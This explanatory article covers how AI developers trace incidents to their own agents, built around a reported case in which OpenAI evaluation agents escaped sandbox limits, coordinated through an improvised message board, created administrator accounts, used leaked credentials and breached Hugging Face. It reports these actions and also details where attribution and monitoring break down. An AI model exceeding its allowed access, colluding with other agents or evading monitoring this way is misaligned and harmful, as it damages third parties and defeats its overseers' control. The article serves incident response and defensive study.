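# How an AI developer can tell that an incident was caused by its own AI agents

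## What has to be established before an incident can be called the work of one's own agent?

In computer security, attribution means working out who or what was responsible for an action on a computer or a network. Usually, a victim is trying to identify an unknown attacker. For companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), the unknown party may now be their own software. Their models can type commands, browse the web and write programs without a person approving each step, and some of those actions have reached systems that nobody at the company meant them to touch. In the best-known case, OpenAI learned in July 2026 that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models and datasets, while taking a cybersecurity test.

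For an AI developer, attribution means establishing which organization, workload (a job on the company's computers), run and model produced an observed action, and stating how confident the developer is in that finding. A general suspicion that an AI was responsible is not enough to act on, because it doesn't identify which of many thousands of running programs to stop.

### Agents, runs and their records

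An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a shell (a command line) or a web browser, that takes a series of actions to complete a task. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, gives it the task, finds requests such as "run this command" in that text, carries them out and returns the results. Each request is a tool call. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this agent harness from an evaluation harness, which runs many tasks at the same time, records the steps and grades the results.

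A run is one execution of an agent on one task, with its own start, end, settings and record. Anthropic's engineers call it a trial, and they repeat each task several times because a model's output varies. Engineers also use the term "training run" for a whole job containing thousands of single executions. The stored record of one run, called its transcript, contains the prompts, the tool calls, the results and often the model's written reasoning.

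The commands execute in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a run can reach. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which each run had its own container (a lightweight kind of sandbox) with a shell, Python, a browser and a package installer, and engineers set the network boundary separately. Traffic from a sandbox to outside systems is called egress. Few developers can forbid egress altogether, because some tasks need web pages or software packages from outside the sandbox.

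### How thousands of runs come to be active at once

Training accounts for much of the volume. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task in a sandbox, software scores the attempt, and the developer uses the score to adjust the model. This cycle repeats many times. Evaluation works almost the same way, except that the developer uses the scores only to measure the model. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that the Chinese developer DeepSeek uses for both. A single job may request 32,000 sandboxes. One unit of about 160 servers handles about three million sandboxes on a typical day, with about 380,000 existing at once at the peak.

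Amazon's figures are smaller but cover only training on coding tasks. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks for 122 training jobs, with at most 11,858 active at once. The number of sandboxes differs from the number of runs because Amazon's system grades an attempt in a second sandbox after the agent has finished in the first.

Developers' own staff also give agents real work. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of records of its internal coding agents over five months. These agents work on the company's code, often alongside the people who wrote it.

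A single DeepSeek server can hold up to 3,200 containers, so an investigator who traces an incident to the right server may still have as many as 3,200 containers that could be its source.

### The five levels

Security researchers noticed long ago that "who did it?" has several correct answers. Clark and Landau, in *Untangling Attribution* (2010), separated the owner of a machine, its location and the individual responsible. Lin, in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016), distinguished the machine, the person at the keys and the party ultimately responsible, and argued that the answer worth seeking depends on what the decision-maker wants to do. With an agent nobody is at the keys. A run takes that place, and a model drives the run, which gives five levels:

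1. The organization whose network, accounts or equipment the action came from.
2. The environment or machine, meaning the cluster, server or sandbox that sent the traffic.
3. The run whose tool call caused the action.
4. The model version, down to the checkpoint (a saved state of a model during training).
5. The person or team that started the run, directly or through an automated job.

The level a developer must identify depends on the decision it is making. Clark and Landau pointed out that stopping a flood of hostile traffic requires only the addresses of the attacking machines, but requires them immediately, while bringing the culprit to justice requires identifying a person and can wait. Similarly, a developer needs to identify the run, or failing that the machine, to stop the activity. It needs the model version to decide which other runs to stop as a precaution, and the team to find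 out what the agent was supposed to be doing.

In an invented case, a university library writes to an AI developer to report that somebody used a leaked password to copy 40,000 catalogue records between 02:14 and 02:31 that morning, and that the requests came from an internet address registered to the developer. The network team finds that the address belongs to a gateway, and the gateway's records lead to one server in the research cluster. The investigators are now certain of the organization and the machine. But 600 sandboxes were active on that server, all behind the same address, and the gateway didn't record which sandbox opened which connection, so they can't identify the run. The scheduler had reserved the whole server for one evaluation, which one team had started to compare two checkpoints. If a sandbox sent the requests, the investigators know the team and have two candidates for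 the model version and 600 for the run, but they can't infer any of these from the evaluation if somebody broke into the server itself.

In one of Amazon's stress tests, 5,904 sandboxes stayed alive until the system cleared them at the end of the job. This happens when a request is cancelled too late, and an investigator can then find a sandbox that no run is using. Yan and colleagues also found that, in an earlier version of the service, an unrelated program on the same cluster could execute commands inside an agent's sandbox. They have since added an access token for each sandbox. Before that, showing that a command ran in a sandbox did not prove that the sandbox's assigned agent had issued it.

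More than one run may also be responsible. Greenblatt (2026), of Redwood Research, reported that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes shared an unsanctioned message board during the week of the Hugging Face intrusion, and that 700 of them joined the attack. The ordinary test of cause is whether the harm would have happened without a given agent. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, a proposed design for keeping evidence about groups of agents, explain that under this test no agent counts as a cause if another would have taken the same step. In such a case, it is sensible to name a set of runs and what each contributed.

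The person at the fifth level may not have asked for anything like what happened. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent software OpenClaw, sorts an agent's actions into those the user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those it initiated by itself and those that remain indeterminate. Identifying the team that started a run therefore doesn't establish how much of the agent's conduct the team requested. There may also be no person at the fifth level. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), evaluators who examined agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI judged that those agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", sets of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

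### Rival explanations

In an example from Lin, network records show that the computer of a supervisor, Susan, deleted a spreadsheet. Susan denies deleting it, but she may have forgotten, be lying, or have been tricked into doing it unknowingly, or someone else may have used her access. An anomaly on an AI developer's network likewise has at least six possible explanations besides "one of our agents did it". For each, the table gives one observation that would count against an agent's run being the cause.

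| Rival explanation | Observation that would tell it apart |
|---|---|
| An outside intruder | The commands arrived over a connection from outside the company, and no harness issued them |
| An employee | A terminal session that the employee opened launched the command directly, with no harness in between |
| A faulty script | The requests repeat in the same form after every error, and running the script again reproduces them |
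| A stolen key | Somebody used the key from an outside network after the run that held it had ended |
| A partner's test | The partner's own logs contain the same requests at the same times |
| Another company's agent | A unique string placed in material the agent reads turns up in the other company's model logs and not in the developer's |

The string in the last row is a canary. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) develops a method for using canaries to trace agents of unknown origin. An authorized investigator puts a distinctive string, such as an odd reference code, where the agent will read it, then asks the companies that host models to search for it in their logs from a narrow window of time. The method works only while the agent is still active and reading.

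Some of the other rows are less conclusive. Many engineers start coding agents from their own terminals and under their own logins, so an investigator who finds an employee's session has to check whether the employee typed the command or launched a harness that issued it. A faulty script differs from an agent in that it doesn't adapt, but an agent can write a script and leave it running, and the repetitive traffic is then the agent's work.

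More than one explanation can be true of the same incident. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used login credentials that other people had left exposed on the internet, so the incident involved both misused credentials and the developer's own agents. An outsider can also take over an agent by planting instructions in text that the agent reads. *Inside the OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the security company Trend Micro, compares an agent that goes off course by itself to an insider threat (harm done by someone with legitimate access) and a hijacked agent to a compromised account. The run belongs to the developer in both cases, but the investigator still needs to know whether the agent was hijacked or went off course by itself.

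According to Lin, investigators usually turn to attribution once they have decided that an incident involved foul play, and they set accidents aside. A developer should not wait for signs of malice before it searches its own runs, because an agent can cause a serious break-in without any person intending harm, and the search may then come too late.

### Why it happened and who is liable

Sardianos and colleagues complain that current practice fails to separate what happened, what caused it and who is accountable, although each question has its own standard of evidence. Attributing an incident to a run establishes what happened and part of the cause. That attribution can be complete without establishing the rest of the cause or who is accountable.

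Explaining why agents behaved as they did takes different methods and more time than identifying whose agents they were. OpenAI publicly named its models as the source of the Hugging Face intrusion on July 21, 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on August 26, after two METR staff and one Redwood researcher had spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand how the agents behaved. Identifying the agents as OpenAI's did not require these findings. It had to come first, because investigators cannot study the transcripts of a run until the run has been found.

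Legal liability depends on matters that aren't recorded in any log, such as what precautions the developer owed to others. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said the company strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. By then the two companies agreed on whose models had done it, but liability was unclear, as was whether the complaint would stand.

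### Why owning the model and the network does not settle it

Chocron and colleagues write that the victim of an agent sees its actions, while the company that hosts the model sees the model calls and the account behind them, and neither can connect the two alone. A developer testing its own models has both kinds of evidence, so connecting them ought to be easy.

Inside the company, however, the two halves of the record are in separate systems. At DeepSeek, the code that drives training and evaluation runs on trusted servers, the sandboxes sit on an isolated network, and a single gateway connects them. The request for a command starts on the trusted servers, and the resulting traffic leaves from the isolated network. To join the two records, an investigator needs an identifier that appears in both and permission to read both.

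The knowledge is also split between teams. A security team typically watches alerts and network records, while researchers keep the transcripts and know what a test asked the agents to do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the board or what it meant. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced its break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

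An agent's traffic also looks much like an engineer's, because agents mostly do engineering work, such as installing packages, copying code repositories and calling cloud services. SecurityBrief New Zealand describes internal agents with access to tools, repositories and workflows resembling those of human staff. At DeepSeek, people and agents manage sandboxes through the same interface and permission system. Trend Micro warns that an alarm tuned to malicious software may not go off when an agent uses its own valid credentials.

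The pace of activity is some help in telling an agent from a person. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a bulletin for network defenders, advises watching for machine accounts that behave like "a very fast, very tireless human". This clue is probably better for detecting many agents than a single one. In the runs that Amazon sampled, the sandbox spent 74 to 91 percent of its time waiting for the model's next action, and an engineer at a terminal also produces bursts of commands followed by pauses.

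A developer can't rule out its own agents as the source of traffic just because their runs were set to have no internet access. Amazon's engineers tested six sandboxes labeled as cut off from outside networks, and all six reached the internet because the software that applied the label had not installed the block.

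## How did OpenAI discover that the intruder at Hugging Face was its own models?

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were also supposed to have no direct internet access. They were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had turned off the filters that stop its public models from doing this kind of work, to measure the most the models could do. The sandboxes could still reach a package server running JFrog's Artifactory, which fetched software from the internet and passed it on. The fullest account is OpenAI's technical report of August 26, 2026, which gives times in UTC.

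### Early signs in May and June

Agents began misusing the package server during training. On May 12, one agent couldn't reach a database file it needed, so it left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into a message board. On May 13, an agent in the same experiment looked for the file on Hugging Face, using a user's login token that anyone could find on the internet.

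By May 26, agents had found a way to make the package server relay their requests to the internet. That day, agents in an unrelated research job found six exposed Hugging Face tokens and used them to create a repository on the platform and run a relay program there. OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the July break-in, but its agents were using other people's Hugging Face accounts about two months before Hugging Face announced an intruder.

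Around the same time, an internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access, but OpenAI's report describes no response.

On the evening of June 26, agents taking ExploitGym obtained administrator rights on the package server and created two administrator accounts for themselves. The next day a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep inside the research environment. Intruders often run port sweeps after getting into a network, trying to connect to many machines to learn which services they run. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that its agents were using the package server as an improvised message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

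The responders correctly traced the activity to OpenAI's own research environment and the evaluation, and they described the two behaviors that would matter most in July. OpenAI hasn't explained why the on-call staff let the evaluation continue. One likely reason is that ExploitGym asks models to attack software, so a port sweep can look like part of the test, and an alert can seem resolved once someone has traced it to a test. But agents in separate sandboxes were not supposed to exchange messages or use the package server to get anywhere else. OpenAI first mentions staff finding an unauthorized administrator account on July 5, so the responders also seem to have missed these accounts, which were less than a day old at the time.

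### The outage of July 4 and 5

The agents kept working for another week, until the package server failed under the load late on July 4. An alert followed on July 5, and responders investigating the outage found an unauthorized user, unauthorized repositories, plug-ins that could run commands and changes to the configuration. These showed that someone had gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI took it offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

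The failure of an overloaded server exposed a compromise that was more than a week old. If the agents had sent fewer requests, the server might have kept running and the compromise might have gone unnoticed for longer.

A rebuilt server came online at 01:16 on July 6. OpenAI removed the login that many research jobs had shared, blocked the routes the agents had used and reported the flaw to JFrog. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. The leaders in charge of this response still didn't know about the message board, although responders had described it eight days earlier. The rebuild also wiped the board as a side effect, according to OpenAI's summary of the incident.

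OpenAI had treated the event as a server break-in and made the usual fixes. At 00:06 on July 8, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, agents reached the internet again by a different route. By 16:01 they had a new message board. The same kind of agents were running the same test, and closing the first route had not changed how they behaved when they got stuck on a task.

### What the agents reached between July 9 and 13

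Some ExploitGym tasks may have no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that got stuck guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers. On July 9 they also took over a publicly accessible application that ran CyberGym, a test related to ExploitGym. The application belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. The takeover gave the agents a base outside OpenAI's network but did not harm Modal's own platform.

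| Time (UTC) | What the agents reached |
|---|---|
| July 9, 08:30 | The Modal customer's application, where they could run their own code |
| July 10, 09:41 | 14 working Hugging Face user tokens, exposed in a public dataset |
| July 11, 04:38 | Internal settings and secrets of a Hugging Face production system |
| July 11, 16:07 | The ability to run commands on a production worker, one of the programs that process uploaded datasets |
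| July 11, 20:18 | A key to Hugging Face's private company network |
| July 11, 21:06 | A working login token for the company's messaging platform |
| July 12, 17:28 | A private CyberGym file of 731 MB, copied into OpenAI's environment |
| July 13, 00:50 | Private source code |

The agents ran commands on 41 production workers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. Agents driven by a research model that OpenAI kept for internal use did most of this. Agents driven by GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, repeated some of the steps and copied some private data.

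The files the intruder opened suggested that it was a model taking a test. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's finding that the intruder opened only five customer datasets, all apparently related to ExploitGym or CyberGym. Someone after money or personal data could have used that much access to take more useful files. But the choice of files didn't show which developer's model was responsible, because the ExploitGym paper and code are public and other companies could have been running the test too.

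OpenAI's list of key events contains no alert from its own monitoring between the July 5 incident and July 19, and the whole intrusion happened between those dates.

### July 16: an announcement without a culprit

Hugging Face detected the intrusion during the week of July 13 through a combination of signals from its security systems, which it uses language models to sort. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes how the company then ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. Within hours, the agents reconstructed the order of events and listed the credentials that the attacker had touched. Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines.

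By then Hugging Face knew that the intruder was an autonomous system of agents spread over many short-lived sandboxes, and that it appeared to use a harness built for security research. The company didn't know whose system it was or which model it used. It named two possibilities, a hosted model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed and an open-weight model without restrictions. In both cases an outsider would have chosen to attack. The company did not name the true explanation, that a developer had lost control of its own models during a test.

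The attack's route made the intruder harder to identify. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later description of the hijacked outside sandbox as a "control, staging, and egress base for the entire campaign". An investigator who traced the traffic back from Hugging Face would therefore first reach a Modal customer who had nothing to do with the attack. Hugging Face reported the attack to the local police, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026).

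The July 16 post contained no network addresses, hostnames or account names, so other companies had no exact identifiers to search for in their own logs. Companies often withhold such details during an investigation because publishing them can warn an attacker or expose an innocent third party. The post did describe a swarm of agents in short-lived sandboxes, a security-research harness and an attack over a weekend. OpenAI had restarted its cybersecurity tests that same week, and some of its responders had known since June 27 that agents in one of those tests were passing messages and moving through the network. In hindsight the description fits OpenAI's agents very well, but on July 16 it would have fitted a criminal group with a good open-weight model about equally well.

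When OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a worried customer on July 17, its own agents had held a forged administrator credential for OpenAI's package server for four days. Nobody at OpenAI had noticed that either.

### July 19 to 21: an alert about something else

At 12:03 on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related calls (requests about accounts and permissions) connected with the package server. A server that distributes software packages would normally make such calls in a predictable way. Investigators later linked the flagged calls to ExploitGym, and at 17:37 they began stopping the active runs.

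In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, and gained full control of a machine in OpenAI's own cloud. In a separate run that day, agents driven by a different internal model found signing material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make a new administrator credential. The activity inside OpenAI therefore came from more than one run.

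None of this pointed to Hugging Face. OpenAI treats the agents' attacks on its own systems as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face compromise, and includes them in its report partly because they set off the alert. The company came upon the Hugging Face intrusion while investigating those attacks. If the agents had stopped on July 13, there would have been no alert on July 19, and OpenAI would probably have had to find the link through Hugging Face's evidence or a later search of old runs.

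In the early hours of July 20, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used as message boards and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. They were also examining a file from an earlier ExploitGym run, stored on the platform of a company OpenAI calls Organization 1. The file led them to a single user's account, where the agents had been storing data and tools. The responders found credentials for Hugging Face among the files preserved from that account.

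OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in. It added that its investigation had also found the hostname of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which draws on a talk OpenAI gave in August, Willison (2026) identifies this exchange as the moment the company learned it was responsible.

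OpenAI (2026) announced this publicly on July 21, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, and said that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is accurate for the activity of July 19, which took place on OpenAI's own systems. But the sentence directly follows a description of the attack on Hugging Face's servers, so a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had detected that attack by itself. The August report makes clear that OpenAI relied on Hugging Face's findings to connect the attack to its own models.

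### What the three matches prove

An indicator is a trace that two investigations can compare, such as a file, an address or a credential. On July 20 the two companies had three indicators in common.

OpenAI held two credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. Both companies were therefore probably looking at the theft of the same secrets, though OpenAI says only that this made a common incident "possible". Hugging Face had also begun replacing other secrets as a precaution, so the replacement of a credential doesn't by itself show that anybody stole it. More than one party can also hold the same credential. OpenAI's agents had picked up exposed Hugging Face tokens in May, in work that OpenAI considers unrelated, and anyone else could have found those tokens in the same way. A secret taken from inside Hugging Face's production systems would be much stronger evidence than a token from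 a public dataset, but OpenAI's report doesn't specify which kind the two credentials were.

**The hostname.** Hugging Face's evidence contained the hostname of OpenAI's package server. This is the only one of the three matches that points to a particular organization, and it also points to a particular part of that organization's network. It doesn't identify the run, because many sandboxes used the same server. It also doesn't prove that an agent was responsible, because an outsider who had broken into OpenAI could have sent traffic through the server, and anyone who knew the hostname could have written it into a script. A hostname is also of little use to someone who doesn't recognize it. On July 16 Hugging Face either hadn't found this one yet or hadn't taken it as a sign of who was responsible.

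Both investigations found the same storage account on Organization 1's platform. The platform has a great many such accounts, so two unrelated intruders are unlikely to choose the same one by chance. The match is therefore stronger evidence than the credentials that the two sets of activity were connected. However, the agents got into the account with a password or key that somebody had leaked in a public archive of pasted text, so others could have got in too. The owner named on the account was a victim.

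The credentials and the account are not independent pieces of evidence, because OpenAI found the credentials in the account. If another intruder had come across the same leaked login and used the account to store what it stole from Hugging Face, OpenAI would have seen both matches even if its own agents had never touched Hugging Face. The hostname is harder to explain this way, because an unrelated intruder would have no obvious reason to use the name of OpenAI's package server unless it had copied the name from files in the account.

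The remaining possibility was an outsider working from inside OpenAI's network. Hugging Face's evidence couldn't exclude this, so OpenAI needed its own records. By July 20, its investigators had linked the unusual calls to ExploitGym. The company has since published extracts from the agents' written reasoning, in which one agent wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token". A trace shared with the victim shows that two investigations concern the same event, but the developer has to examine what its own agents did to learn which run was responsible.

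Identifying the models took longer than identifying the company. The July 21 announcement named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later, OpenAI clarified that the second model was an internal research prototype it had never meant to release. By July 23, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down every job that used that family of models. On July 29, they found one more checkpoint from the family still running and shut it down, so for more than a week after announcing that its models were responsible, OpenAI didn't have a complete list of where they were.

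### Knowing the source and knowing what it means

OpenAI faced two different problems, which need different remedies. On June 27, it knew where the suspicious activity came from but didn't see how serious it was. On July 16, the attack on Hugging Face was plainly serious, but OpenAI didn't know that its own agents were responsible.

For the first one, more logging would probably have done little, because the responders had already found the right evaluation. They needed a clear statement of what the test allowed its agents to do, so that they could see that the agents had gone beyond it, and a way to get their finding to people with the authority to act on it. Their description of the message board had not reached the leaders who handled the July 5 outage. Even stopping the evaluation on June 27 might only have delayed what followed. OpenAI intervened fairly forcefully on July 5, but the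 agents were back on the internet within three days because the company had treated the problem as a flaw in a server. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page it kept updating into September, that it had initially understood the incident "primarily as a security issue", and only later as a case of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

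On July 16, OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence, but neither had a reason to show it to the other until OpenAI found the credentials. Once they compared notes, they made the connection the same day. Either company could have started that comparison sooner. Hugging Face could have privately sent its list of hostnames and accounts to the large AI developers and asked whether anyone recognized them. When OpenAI read about an attack by agents with a security-research harness, it could have checked whether any of its own cybersecurity runs had contacted Hugging Face that weekend. Neither step required certainty, and OpenAI could have done its check without outside help.

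The people involved did not know how the incident would end, but OpenAI accepts that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes more bluntly that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI may also have received more general warnings. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces the opening of a *New York Times* report, which said that two employees had told executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time.

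The public learned of the early signs late. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on July 27, gave a detailed technical timeline of the attack from the victim's side. OpenAI added a short list of points the next day, and Forlini (2026) contrasted the two in her headline, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Willison's timeline of OpenAI's August talk includes the message board and the July outage but not the June 27 alert, which OpenAI described in its August 26 report.

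Outsiders have checked only part of this history. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings. The independent review by METR (2026) and Redwood Research covered the agents' behavior but not OpenAI's investigation. The account of what OpenAI's staff knew on June 27, July 5 and July 19 therefore comes mainly from OpenAI itself. Much of it is embarrassing to the company, which is some reason to believe it.

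### Would OpenAI's present monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI now uses AI systems to read its agents' written reasoning and actions during training and evaluation, looking for signs of cheating, data theft or attempts to get around safeguards. Before the incident, it did this mainly for the coding agents its staff used, and much less for research runs like these. The company claims that if its current system had been running in July, it would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

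The dates make this plausible. If the breach began at 04:38 on July 11, when the agents first obtained secrets from a production system, a page more than a day earlier would have gone out by the early morning of July 10. By then, agents had been reaching the internet for over two days and using their new message board for about a day and a half. Some of them described what they were doing in plain words, so a monitor that read their reasoning would have had plenty of evidence to find. OpenAI also tested its auto-review system, a second model that checks an agent's riskier actions before they happen, on runs from the incident, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

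But these tests used an incident whose outcome was already known. While reviewing past runs, OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to recognize the kinds of behavior that had occurred in this one, so a good result on the same events is weaker evidence than a good result on new ones. OpenAI's report also doesn't state how often the system would have paged staff about harmless runs over the same period. That figure matters because cybersecurity tests produce a lot of legitimate activity that looks alarming, and people who receive many false alarms learn to dismiss them.

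Staff also have to act on a page. In June, the monitoring tool worked, and responders traced the port sweep to the right evaluation two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, but the on-call staff let the evaluation continue. OpenAI has since written new rules for what staff must do when the system pages them.

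## What must be logged to tie a network event to one particular run?

The hostname that Hugging Face found in its evidence pointed to OpenAI's package server, which many runs shared. To trace activity on a shared machine to one run, an investigator needs records from several systems, and each record must share an identifier with the next. The search starts with an internet address and a time, which a victim can usually supply, and ends with the person or automated job that started the run.

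### The chain of records

The table lists the joins in the order an investigator makes them.

| Records to join | Identifier that joins them | What the investigator can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's log and network gateway | Public address, port and time | Which of the company's connections the victim saw |
| Gateway and machine | Internal address and port | Which machine sent the traffic |
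| Machine and container | Container ID, with start and end times | Which container on the machine was the source |
| Container and process | Process ID and start time | Which program opened the connection |
| Process and tool call | Tool-call ID | Whether the agent asked for that program to run |
| Tool call and run | Run ID | Which transcript to read |
| Run and model version | Checkpoint ID | Which other runs use the same model |
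| Run and task | Task ID and settings | What the agent was allowed to do |
| Run and person | Job ID and the login that submitted it | Whom to ask about the run |

In the invented case of the university library, the investigators got stuck at the third row, with 600 sandboxes on one server. Suppose the developer had kept every record. The library's log shows a request at 02:14:07 from port 41822 at the developer's public address. The gateway's entry for that port and second gives the server's internal address, and the server's connection log identifies container 417. Inside that container, process 2291 opened the connection. It was a download program that a shell had started a second earlier. The harness had labeled the shell with the ID of tool call 37, which belongs to run 8812. The run's settings list the checkpoint, the task and the job, and the job's record includes an engineer's login.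 The investigators can look up every link in this chain without guessing what the agent was trying to do.

The start times matter because Linux reuses process numbers. By the time anyone investigates, number 2291 may have belonged to several programs.

Where two systems share no identifier, investigators have to match their records by time, which works badly on a busy server. If the 600 sandboxes in the library case were idle as often as Amazon's (74 to 91 percent of the time), between 54 and 156 of them would be running a command at any given moment. Clocks that disagree and gateways that rewrite addresses make matching even harder.

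A chain of nine joins also fails more often than any single join. If each join worked 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chain would be complete in about 63 percent of cases (0.95 to the ninth power). Real failures tend to occur together, because a gateway that keeps no log breaks the chain for every run whose traffic passes through it.

Two features of OpenAI's research environment made it harder to trace a network event to one run. Many research jobs shared the same login for the package server, so the login in the server's records didn't distinguish one job from another. An internal address could still have done so, if the server logged it. When agents used the server as a relay, their traffic also left from the server's address instead of a sandbox's. OpenAI had recognized the problem in advance, since it designed its network controls partly to prevent "insufficient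 attribution or visibility into a model's network actions".

An investigator who has identified the container also needs to match the process to a tool call, because one run's code can execute in another run's container. Beginning on July 9, agents in one evaluation replaced a trusted container image in the package server's cache with their own. If another evaluation had started a container from that image, the first run's code would have executed inside the second run's sandbox. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. If it had, an investigator who checked only the container would have blamed the wrong run. The tool-call records would have exposed the mistake, because the second run's harness had never requested the command.

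### Tracing back from an effect

The lookups above work when a tool call directly starts the program that causes the trouble. But agents also write scripts that run later, and they leave files that other runs pick up. To trace events through these scripts and files, an investigator needs a provenance graph. *Minos* (2026) defines this as a directed acyclic graph whose nodes are processes, files and network connections, and whose edges are causal dependencies between them, such as one process starting another or writing a file.

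*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that logs give the order of events, but working out how those events depend on each other requires a graph. For example, a log can show that a file appeared before a connection opened, but an investigator also needs to know whether the program that opened the connection had read that file.

Researchers at the University of Michigan worked out the basic method in 2003 with a tool called BackTracker. It records system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel (the core of the operating system) when they start a process or read a file. The investigator picks a suspicious file, process or connection, and BackTracker reads the log backwards from there. Suppose a log contains these six events:

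1. The harness starts shell S.
2. S writes script F.
3. The system's scheduler starts process P.
4. P reads F.
5. P connects to the library.
6. Shell T writes to F.

The investigator starts from the connection at time 5. Event 6 came too late to affect it, so T stays out of the graph. Event 5 brings in P. Event 4 brings in F, but only as it stood at time 4, and event 3 brings in the scheduler. Event 2 brings in S, because S wrote the script before P read it, and event 1 brings in the harness, even though the harness never started P. BackTracker gives each object in the graph a time limit and ignores anything that happened to the object after that.

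The researchers tested BackTracker on a honeypot, a computer they had left open to attack. After an intruder's program altered the login software, a day's log contained 155,344 objects and about 1.2 million events. Tracing back from the altered file cut this to 5,281 objects and 9,825 events, and filtering out common background activity left 24 objects and 28 events. One of the researchers had found the intruder's program and run it out of curiosity, so the damage came from the researcher's own session. The resulting graph still linked the altered file, through the program file, to the web server the intruder had used to get in.

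An AI developer has to trace a network event across several machines, because the harness, sandbox, package server and gateway are usually separate. Both ends of a connection must keep records that an investigator can match. King, Mao and colleagues, in *Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality*, extended backward tracing to several machines, starting from an alert. More recently, *Minos* used a team of language-model agents to do the tracing and tested them on 14 attack scenarios. This could save investigators time on large graphs, but a person still needs to check the edges that the models rely on.

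### Dependency explosion

The main weakness of these graphs is dependency explosion, in which a long-lived process appears to depend on everything it has ever interacted with. The operating system records what goes into a process and what comes out, but not which input led to which output. If a package server has handled 40,000 requests by the time it opens a suspicious connection, the graph contains 40,000 possible causes, and each leads back to further causes.

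The Michigan researchers ran into a small version of this problem. A common Linux shell reads a file of past commands when it starts and writes to it when it exits, so every login session seemed to depend on all the earlier ones. They set BackTracker to ignore that file and a few others like it. Ignoring files is riskier with AI agents, because the agents may be communicating through a file that looks irrelevant. An investigator who filtered out the package server's stored files in July would have removed the agents' message board from the analysis.

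A better remedy is to split a long-running process into units of execution. For a web server, a unit can be the work it does for one request. An output then depends only on the inputs in its own unit, so with one unit per request, the suspicious connection has one candidate request instead of 40,000. The software has to mark where each unit begins and ends. It must also keep the links between units when one request stores something that a later request uses, or the graph will omit the way one agent influenced another.

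For an agent, natural units are a prompt or a tool call.

### Joining the model's request to what the machine did

System-call records don't show why a program ran. Transcripts show the model's requests, but a single request to run a script may trigger hundreds of system calls that don't appear in the transcript. Several recent tools are designed to link the two kinds of record.

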